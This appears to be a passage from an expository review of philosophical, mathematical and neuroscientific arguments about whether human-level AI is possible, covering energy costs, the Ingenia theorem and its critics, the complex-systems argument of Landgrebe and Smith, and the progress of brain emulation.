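Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues from biology instead of an imaginary case. By "biological naturalism" he means the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Seth finds no division in the brain like the one between a computer's software and hardware. For example, some of the electrical pulses that neurons fire seem to protect the cells from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same pulse may both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, unlike computers. He suggests that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of the brain's predictions about the state of the body, and that these predictions originally served to keep the body alive.

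Seth also considers a well-known argument that experience does not depend on the material. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that their experience would fade while they went on talking about it as before. Seth reports Block's reply that this begs the question, because if experience does depend on the material, it would change during the operation whether or not the patient could tell. This dispute, too, is about experience, and both sides assume that the behaviour would stay the same.

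Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, so he allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent. Unlike a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet, a simulated chess player produces real moves. Seth also raises the possibility, without claiming to have shown it, that some forms of intelligence rely on processes in living matter that no computer can imitate well enough. This would limit the weaker claim only if no other method could achieve the same results.

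For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts in February and March 2025 how likely it was that digital minds are possible in principle. The median answer was 90% and the mean was 86.4%. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, so these figures are not estimates of whether machines can match human ability. They also asked how likely it was that digital minds would arrive before AGI, which they defined as AI that at least matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5%, so most respondents evidently thought that ability could come without experience. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important.

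### What thinking costs in energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, gives an argument that does bear on performance. It has four steps:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that uses it.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard supports the first two steps with examples from biology and engineering. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. He accepts the theory that human brains could grow so large only after cooking made food easier to digest. Speed also takes energy, and an animal that recognises predators too slowly gets eaten. Mathematical results about what computers can calculate, including the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle about simulating physical processes,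 do not account for energy use or speed. He points out that a neural network built from toilet paper would be useless, even if it could in theory compute the right answers.

Simulating a brain on a computer might take millions of times as much power as the brain itself, which uses about 20 watts. The largest supercomputers in 2025 did roughly 50 billion calculations per second for each watt. If simulating a brain at normal speed takes 10 exaflops, which is 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a computer that efficient would need 200 megawatts, or ten million times as much as the brain. (The true number of calculations depends on how much of the brain's detail matters, which is unknown.) Thagard cites a 2020 estimate of half a gigawatt for an artificial network the size of a human brain, which is 25 million times as much as the brain uses.

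At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 200 megawatts costs $20,000 an hour. That is affordable for an experiment but too expensive for replacing an accountant. The power demand is a bigger problem for the argument that emulated researchers could surpass people through speed and numbers, because that would require far more efficient hardware. Running the simulation a thousand times faster would take 200 gigawatts, and a hundred such copies would take 20 terawatts, nearly six times the average output of all the world's power stations.

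Even so, Thagard's conclusion is narrower than step 4 suggests. He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. In that sense, information processing certainly depends on its material, since changing the material can make processing slower or more expensive. It doesn't follow that only one material will work. Thagard admits that "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, and says he claims only that substrate independence fails in important cases. He also accepts that engineers might achieve full AI by methods that ignore how human minds work.

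Some of his own evidence suggests that design matters as well as material. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate some features of nerve cells, can use much less energy than ordinary processors, although most are also made of silicon. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 of these chips, which would use about 6 kilowatts. That is 300 times what a brain uses, rather than ten million times. The comparison favors the chip, because its neurons are far simpler than real ones, but it shows that a different design can greatly reduce energy use without a change of material.

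The ten-million-fold gap also applies only to a machine that imitates a brain. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone on a tiny fraction of a watt, whereas a simulated brain doing the same calculation would use 200 megawatts. Learning can take a lot of energy too, but copies of a program can share the results of one training run. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, and each person has to learn separately. If training a program took 35 million kilowatt-hours, it would use as much energy as 10,000 brains do in that time, but every copy of the program would benefit. Energy will certainly limit how many powerful systems people can run and what it is worth using them for. But it would rule out superhuman AI in silicon only if every design needed too much energy, and Thagard doesn't argue that.

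### Practical medium dependence

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) makes the point about resources more exact. She calls a system's abilities practically medium independent if a formal description of the system meets two conditions. People must be able to implement the description in a fundamentally different material with resources they could realistically have, and it must be rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do. Ordinary computers meet both conditions, but she argues that the brain probably doesn't, because meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. Present neural networks are feasible to run but leave out nearly all of the brain's chemistry. A description that included the chemistry might account for everything the brain does, but would take far too many resources to run.

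Much of the brain's signalling depends on chemistry, so the chemistry is difficult to leave out. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release and that passes through cell membranes. As Seth explains, a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, in an unmanageable number of places.

Chirimuuta's main argument is that evolution would have favoured brains that exploited the peculiarities of their material, because food was scarce and neurons use a lot of energy. A brain whose fine details made no difference to its abilities would be wasting most of its capacity. For example, a person who signals with an arm sends one bit per signal if the only positions are "up" and "down", but four bits with the same arm if the receiver can tell 16 angles apart. The richer code is harder to transfer to, say, a lamp with an on-off switch, because it depends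 on what is peculiar to arms.

This is a good reason to expect brains to be hard to copy, but it doesn't establish how hard. Brains have to keep working while their cells and chemistry change, so they must tolerate some variation in the details. Chirimuuta made a similar point herself in a 2018 review that Cao quotes. In the new paper she acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and she cites an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one. She leaves it to others to estimate how much computation the chemistry would require. Until someone does, it is unclear whether a full simulation is only impractical today or would need more energy than people could ever supply.

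Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like AGI" is not feasible on digital hardware. She uses the phrase for a machine that has the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and achieves them by approximating whatever algorithms the brain uses. She allows that artificial networks may have, or come to have, an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. Superhuman AI could work in this alien way, so her conclusion doesn't rule out AI that exceeds humans across many domains.

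Part of Chirimuuta's argument may count against the claim that AI can exceed humans across many domains. She suspects that matching the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency would take living cells, or something very like them. Robustness and adaptability are part of performance, since a system that fails when conditions change slightly, or that needs thousands of examples where a person needs two, is worse at many tasks, however well it does on others. A different design might overcome these weaknesses, but only tests of actual machines can show whether one does.

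Efficiency matters less to a program that runs in a data centre than to a robot that carries its own power supply. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a large sandwich. A robot that must act alone in a forest or on the sea floor, with no radio link to a larger computer, could need something close to living tissue to match a person while using a similar amount of energy.

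## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose inferred that the human mind is not such a system. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises their idea, insightful people can see that many of these systems are consistent, and so know something that the systems can't derive. The standard reply is that people can't always see this. Anyone can prove that *if* a given system is consistent, then a certain sentence is true although the system can't prove it, but the system can prove that conditional too. To know something the system can't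 derive, a person would have to know that it is consistent, and nobody could simply see this of a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Mathematicians also sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on inconsistent systems. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency, provided that "consistency" means that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction, which is weaker than the sentence Gödel used.

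### Dr. Ingenia's task

More recent arguments mostly concern what people can do in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that computationalism is true and that a program that behaves as people do therefore exists, but they offer a proof that nobody can feasibly find it.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like or human-level AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia can draw perfect examples, whereas real engineers work mostly with text from the internet, which contains errors and has lost its original context. Dr. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easy on purpose because, they reason, if it is infeasible under these conditions, it must be infeasible under worse ones.

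They call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia gets a way to sample from a distribution D, which covers the situations people face and what they do in them, and a limit K on the length of the program. With probability at least δ(n), Dr. Ingenia must find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D and written as a string of n binary digits, and A(s) is what the AI does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might display in s. Vertical bars denote the number of behaviours in a set, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a random guess is human-like. ε(n) is the margin by which the AI must beat random guessing. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

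Suppose a situation takes 100 binary digits to describe (n = 100), and ten out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. Guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n², or 1/10,000, the AI has to succeed only 1.01% of the time, and the learning method has to produce such an AI only once in 10,000 attempts.

The time needed for an intractable task grows faster than any fixed power of n. With n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

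### The proof

The proof works by way of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thinking. Someone can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. There is a limit k on the length of programs, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts y from x every time, or no program within the limit is right with a probability above

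1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)),

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n). If n is 10,000 and δ is one half, the second term is less than 10⁻³⁰, so in that case every program within the limit might as well toss a coin. The problem is to find out which case holds.

A cipher helps show why it can be hard to tell perfect prediction from coin-tossing. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, although a short program that contains the key predicts every digit. People who find no pattern therefore can't tell whether there is none or whether they have failed to find the key. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no fast general method is known. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), computer scientists consider NP-hardness enough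 to call a problem intractable, although they have not proved that fast methods for these problems can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some feasible method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a person's behaviour, and let M learn from these pairs, with K equal to k. There are only two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time.
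3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on new pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program within the limit could do this. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because M would have found something better than guessing.
5. This procedure would be a feasible solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So there is no such method M.

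The repeated runs make up for the low success rate the task allows. If M succeeds once in 10,000 runs on average, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that no AI system built so far can have solved AI-by-Learning, because each came from a procedure that finished in a feasible time or that its engineers cut short. They argue that any such system, however impressive it looks, must differ from people in an enormous number of situations, so it is at best a "decoy". They apply the conclusion to general capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a feasible way to make and join the pieces would be a feasible way to make the whole.

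Van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the claim in a 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. In a Radboud University news item about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even astronomical resources would not bring technology companies close to human-level cognition.

The theorem's standard is so low that it is hard to believe existing systems fail to meet it. If the behaviours are typed replies of 100 characters, nearly all possible replies are gibberish, so guessing almost never produces a human-like one. A chatbot that writes ordinary English beats guessing by a huge margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem describes what happens as situations become more and more complex, and that people have tried chatbots only in fairly simple ones. That is a fair description of such theorems,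 but it means this one can't show that any particular system is a decoy.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that D stands for two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the cipher-like pairs that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Step 2 applies M to those pairs, so it assumes that M can learn from any distribution.

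Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that by AI-by-Learning they mean finding a method that works regardless of D, and their appendix does describe such a method. On that reading the proof is valid, but it shows only that no feasible method can learn everything that a computer can feasibly do, which has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. To reach their conclusion about AI, they would have to prove that no feasible method can learn human behaviour.

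Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People who play chess follow the rules, so a learner can ignore nearly all the ways the pieces could be moved around the board. People who write English rarely produce random letters. The situations people respond to have structure too. Photographs, for example, contain objects made of parts, which are made of edges and textures.

Guerzhoy also applies the proof to a task that machines have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what is in them. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" throughout the proof leaves every step as valid as before. The proof would then imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, but a neural network did it in 2012. Guerzhoy adds a trivial task in case someone replies that the engineers solved an intractable problem by luck. The task is to sort pictures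 by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A program can do this by adding up numbers, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn.

A problem that is hard in general can have easy cases, so it is a mistake to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. The satisfiability problem, for example, is like drawing up a guest list that meets a set of conditions, such as "Anna or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of conditions. But if each condition mentions at most two guests, there is a fast method. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* cites a 1974 result by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin that the time needed to find proofs in the elementary algebra of the real numbers grows exponentially in the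 worst case, but students find such proofs every day because their exercises are not the worst cases.

This also undermines the reasoning that real engineers must face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. The engineers have worse data, but they have to learn only human behaviour, whereas the proof requires Dr. Ingenia to cope with every distribution that a computer can sample.

### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns to others before it has seen enough data to decide between them. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably guess that 10 comes next, although infinitely many rules fit the same four numbers. If every continuation were equally likely, 10 would be no better than any other guess. The No Free Lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. A method does well on a particular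 kind of problem when its bias suits that kind.

Convolutional neural networks, the standard example, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so what they learn about a cat's ear in one corner also helps them recognise an ear in another. This bias works well for photographs but would be useless for pictures of random dots. Under the Ingenia Theorem, M can have any bias but must succeed on every distribution, and no bias is good for all of them. Engineers who want a machine to learn human behaviour need only a bias that suits human behaviour.

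Children have a suitable bias, since they learn to behave like the people around them. But they inherited it through long evolution, and its existence doesn't mean engineers can find it or write it into a program. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover a suitable bias for AGI, and claims only that nobody has proved they won't.

One could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce results that look random. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a learner that sees the written steps has an easier task than one that sees only the answers. If a person encrypts a message with a secret list of random numbers, neither a learner nor another person can predict the result without the list, so this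 failure would not distinguish machines from people. And if the training data include an algorithm's code, the learner may not have to work out the algorithm from examples. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of an important and unlearnable part of it, and no such description exists.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have *proved* human-level AI infeasible. It doesn't show that human behaviour is feasible to learn, which remains a question for experiment. He also agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. The lack of such a proof is a reason to distrust confident predictions of AGI, but it is little evidence that attempts to build it will fail, because engineers rarely have a proof of success before they build something.

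### Complex systems

Another argument is about mathematical models instead of computing time. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They published a second edition in 2025 and a short reply to objections, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, in October 2026.

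Landgrebe and Smith start from the idea that a computer can only run algorithms, and that algorithms carry out mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no computer, however fast, can reproduce what the system does. They argue that nobody can construct such a model of a complex system, which they distinguish from a complicated one. An airliner is complicated, but engineers can write down how its parts interact. In a complex system, such as the weather or a stock market, the parts and their interactions change over time, energy flows in from outside, and small differences can have large effects. They regard the brain and the social world around it as two such systems. Even in an ordinary conversation, each remark changes the speakers' intentions and the context in which they interpret the next remark.

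The formal part of the argument relies on the idea of ergodicity. Imagine all the states that a system could be in, and a rule that carries each state to the next without changing the overall probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region of states that no history ever enters or leaves has a probability of 0 or 1. In other words, it doesn't divide into separate regions in which different histories stay trapped. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for an ergodic system the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories at one moment. For a quantity X that changes with time t, this means that

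lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average of X over an ever longer time T, and E[X] is the average of X over the possible histories. A process is non-ergodic with respect to X if the time average doesn't converge or converges to a value other than E[X].

Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one die rolled a thousand times and a thousand dice rolled once will both average about 3.5. Handedness is not ergodic, because hardly anyone switches between right and left. Over a year, a right-handed person signs with the right hand nearly every time, but across the population only about 90% of signatures are made with the right hand.

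Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. These numbers average 1.05, so the average wealth over all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round. Suppose that four people start with $100 each and that their two rounds turn out in the four possible ways. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. Over a long series, wins and losses are about equally common, and each win paired with a loss multiplies your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the average over all possible histories is about $13,150, but a typical player has 52 cents, and only about 14% of players have more than they started with.

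Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning. A program learns by reducing its average error on n training examples,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. What matters in use is the expected error on new cases. R̂ is a reliable guide to it only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the new cases always come partly from somewhere else, and a low training error guarantees nothing.

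One reply is that the gamble is non-ergodic and yet easy to model. The distribution of the players' wealth changes after every round, but the two multipliers stay the same. A program that studied past amounts of wealth would learn little of lasting use, but one that studied the ratio of each amount to the one before would soon find the rule. It could then work out a better strategy, such as staking only a quarter of one's wealth each round. This multiplies wealth by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round instead of a loss of about 5%.

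Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which may lack such a recurring pattern. Their argument would then depend on the absence of stable patterns rather than on non-ergodicity itself. That is a much stronger claim about the world, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't support it. They are right that a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance once conditions change. But a system without that guarantee may still succeed, and people have no such guarantee either.

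### Universal approximation and the simulation of physics

Supporters of AGI also sometimes appeal to mathematics. In 1989, George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved that neural networks with a single hidden layer are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network of this kind approximates it as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a system senses to what it does, it seems to follow that a large enough network could be intelligent.

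Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training on a limited amount of data will find it. This is correct, and van Rooij and colleagues emphasise the same point. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas the right response in a complex environment keeps changing. This is less convincing. The right reply to "Yes" depends on the question before it, but a program can take the whole conversation as its input, and the function from conversations to replies may change much less than the replies do. Still, universal approximation alone does not show that AGI can be built.

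A deeper objection to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer, can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense that Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, some computer could simulate it.

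Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, though they don't suggest that the mind is more than physical. They also point out that a simulation needs the equations that govern the system and its exact starting state. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all this, so they are surely right that the principle doesn't make a particle-by-particle copy feasible. But this difficulty doesn't affect copies that leave out most of the detail.

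They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single history and would not predict an open environment. That is also true of the original brain. A simulated engineer would be as good an engineer as the living one even if it could forecast the future no better.

### Acting well without a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also materialists, so by their own account a physical system copes with a non-ergodic world, even though nobody has a mathematical model of either the system or the world. They therefore need to explain why people couldn't build another such system.

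Landgrebe and Smith answer that engineers need a model of whatever they build. But engineers train neural networks without writing down a model of their finished behaviour. They specify a learning procedure, and the behaviour that results from the procedure and the data often surprises them. Turing's proposal to build a child machine and teach it relied on the same idea. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a trained network is still an algorithm, and so can capture only regular patterns. To complete the argument, they would have to show that brains cope by some means other than finding patterns regular enough to be useful, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't show this.

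In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) argues that people's best tools for coping with hurricanes are computer models, which are approximate and often wrong. Either such models are good enough for coping, in which case a machine could use them too, or people don't cope with hurricanes either. Simon also mentions DART, the mission in which NASA deliberately hit an asteroid with a spacecraft. The motion of even three bodies that attract one another by gravity generally has no exact solution, but NASA needed only a close enough approximation.

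Simon then distinguishes between copying an individual and building something of the same kind. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but models can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy a particular person's brain well enough to predict what that person will do next year. This would be a problem for mind uploading, but AGI requires only a system with human-level intelligence. If such a system had to be complex in the way brains are, Simon sees no clear reason why a computer couldn't have that kind of complexity. Neural network training, for example, is itself non-ergodic, because different runs can get permanently stuck in different places.

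Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, criticises the word "impossible". Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Landgrebe and Smith claim an impossibility of this kind, but according to Rapaport they show at most that *existing* mathematics can't model complex systems. They cite eminent physicists who thought that no future mathematics would do so either. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunters could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

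This criticism is sound, but it gives supporters of AGI only limited help, because AGI could be logically possible and still be out of reach for centuries if building it required a mathematical advance as great as calculus. Rapaport's other criticism, that AGI doesn't need a complete model, matters more because it applies even if the mathematics never improves. A self-driving car doesn't have to be perfectly safe to drive as well as a person, since people have accidents too. Similarly, a program that misses a pun or misreads an emergency makes mistakes that people also make.

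Partial models may even be better than complete ones, because any creature that has to act in time must ignore most of what is going on around it. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would never take off, but a few facts about temperature and volume are enough to fly. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

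Landgrebe and Smith don't have to demand perfection, however. They can say that no model will ever be good enough to deal with truly new situations. That is a prediction about how machines perform, and they do predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material is absent from their training data. Such tests could count against them as well as for them. (They also criticise the tests that AI companies use now, but accept that faulty tests don't prove AGI impossible.)

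### Copying people and surpassing them

In AI-by-Learning, a behaviour counts as correct only if a person might have behaved the same way. A chess program that finds a winning move no human would consider therefore fails in that situation. A system can be far above human level at a task because it is *not* human-like, yet van Rooij and colleagues write about "human-like or -level" AI as if the two went together. Even if their proof were repaired, it would limit only how closely a machine can resemble people.

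The proof allows Dr. Ingenia to use any method, but it doesn't extend to superhuman AI, because the goal is still a system that behaves as people do. A program that learns chess by playing against itself is trained to win instead. It needs no examples of human play, and the results of its games show whether it is improving. There are surely tasks that no program can feasibly learn this way either, but a general theorem proving this would again not show which tasks those are.

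In some domains, though, doing well depends on behaving in ways that people accept. A machine that comforts a frightened child or settles a dispute between neighbours has to anticipate how people will react and say things that make sense to them. If someone did prove that human behaviour is infeasible to learn, machines might always be poor at such work and still surpass everyone in mathematics, engineering and many other fields. Those machines would be superhuman in many domains without being AGI, if AGI has to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

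Landgrebe and Smith's argument is broader because it concerns the world in which any intelligent system has to act, whether or not the system copies people. But people also find it hard to act in an unpredictable world. Neither a person nor a program can reliably forecast next year's stock market, though one may still lose less money than the other.

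## What simulated brains show

Chalmers's emulation argument assumes that people will be able to copy a brain's workings within centuries. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to do this for small animals, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review how far they have got. (Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the review, also built one of the main models of the fly brain, and he holds shares in Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains.)

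### What an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, whereas an emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. Emulation is attractive because people can expect a copy with the right internal causes to behave correctly in situations that nobody has tested.

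Simulating a brain takes a wiring diagram, called a connectome, recordings of activity and a working model. To get the connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The recordings have to come from a living animal. In the most common method, neurons glow when they are active, but the microscope usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch many of the individual electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send. To build the model, researchers write equations for the neurons and their connections and adjust them until the simulated activity matches the recordings.

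The wiring diagram alone is not enough. It gives the number of synapses, the contact points through which one neuron affects another. But it doesn't give the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Electron microscope images also show little about which chemicals a synapse uses. The neuroscientist Eve Marder points out in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that fly connectomes omit electrical synapses, which can provide parallel routes through the same circuit. A connectome also records a single moment, although connections change with experience.

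Some signals between neurons don't use synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on cells some distance away. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in a worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because of chemical signalling outside the synapses.

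### From worm to human

The table gives figures from the report and from its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in several individuals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, in both sexes | tens of thousands |
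| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain) | about a million |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007% of the brain) | small samples, in patients |

The worm is the strongest evidence that a connectome may not lead quickly to an emulation. Its wiring diagram came out in 1986, and forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but doesn't learn or find its way by smell. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does, and it passes information from brain to body and back. But it includes only 136 neurons, and its makers could check the electrical behaviour of just five of them against recordings from real cells.

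Other researchers trained artificial networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its earlier activity, without modeling the biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. In the type of network that improved most with more data, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. Thirty times as much data is nearly five doublings, which would divide the error by about nine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this much data, from some 8,400 worms, would extend the predictions to 180 steps, or about two minutes.

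Worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. It isn't clear whether a model has to reproduce these differences. They may make each worm an individual, or most of them may have no effect on its behavior.

For mammals, the main problem used to be the cost of mapping the brain. The price per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm, in today's money, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Photographs of a whole human brain would take up one to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

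Computing power is a smaller obstacle. By the web summary's estimate, simulating a human brain with simplified neurons would take 10 exaflops (the figure used in the earlier energy calculation) and one to three petabytes of memory. Today's leading AI chips hold up to 288 gigabytes each, so 3,500 to 10,500 of them would have enough memory. Moving data between the chips fast enough would be harder.

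Recording brain activity is the hardest problem to solve. It has to be done while the brain is working, unlike microscopy of a dead brain, which can take years, and light and electrodes can reach only part of a living brain without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's function depends on its structure and chemistry, then using those rules to infer what can't be recorded in larger animals. The emulation route to human-level AI therefore depends heavily on whether such rules exist and whether those found in flies and fish also apply to people.

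### A fly that tastes sugar

The best evidence that structure reveals function comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model works the same way. It has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T

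dg/dt = −g/τ

V₀, the voltage of a neuron at rest, is −52 millivolts. Without input, v drifts back to V₀ at a rate set by T (20 milliseconds). The input, g, fades at a rate set by τ (5 milliseconds). When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by that much for each inhibitory one. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. A spike through one excitatory synapse raises v by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so it takes about 160 such synapses acting at once to make a resting neuron fire.

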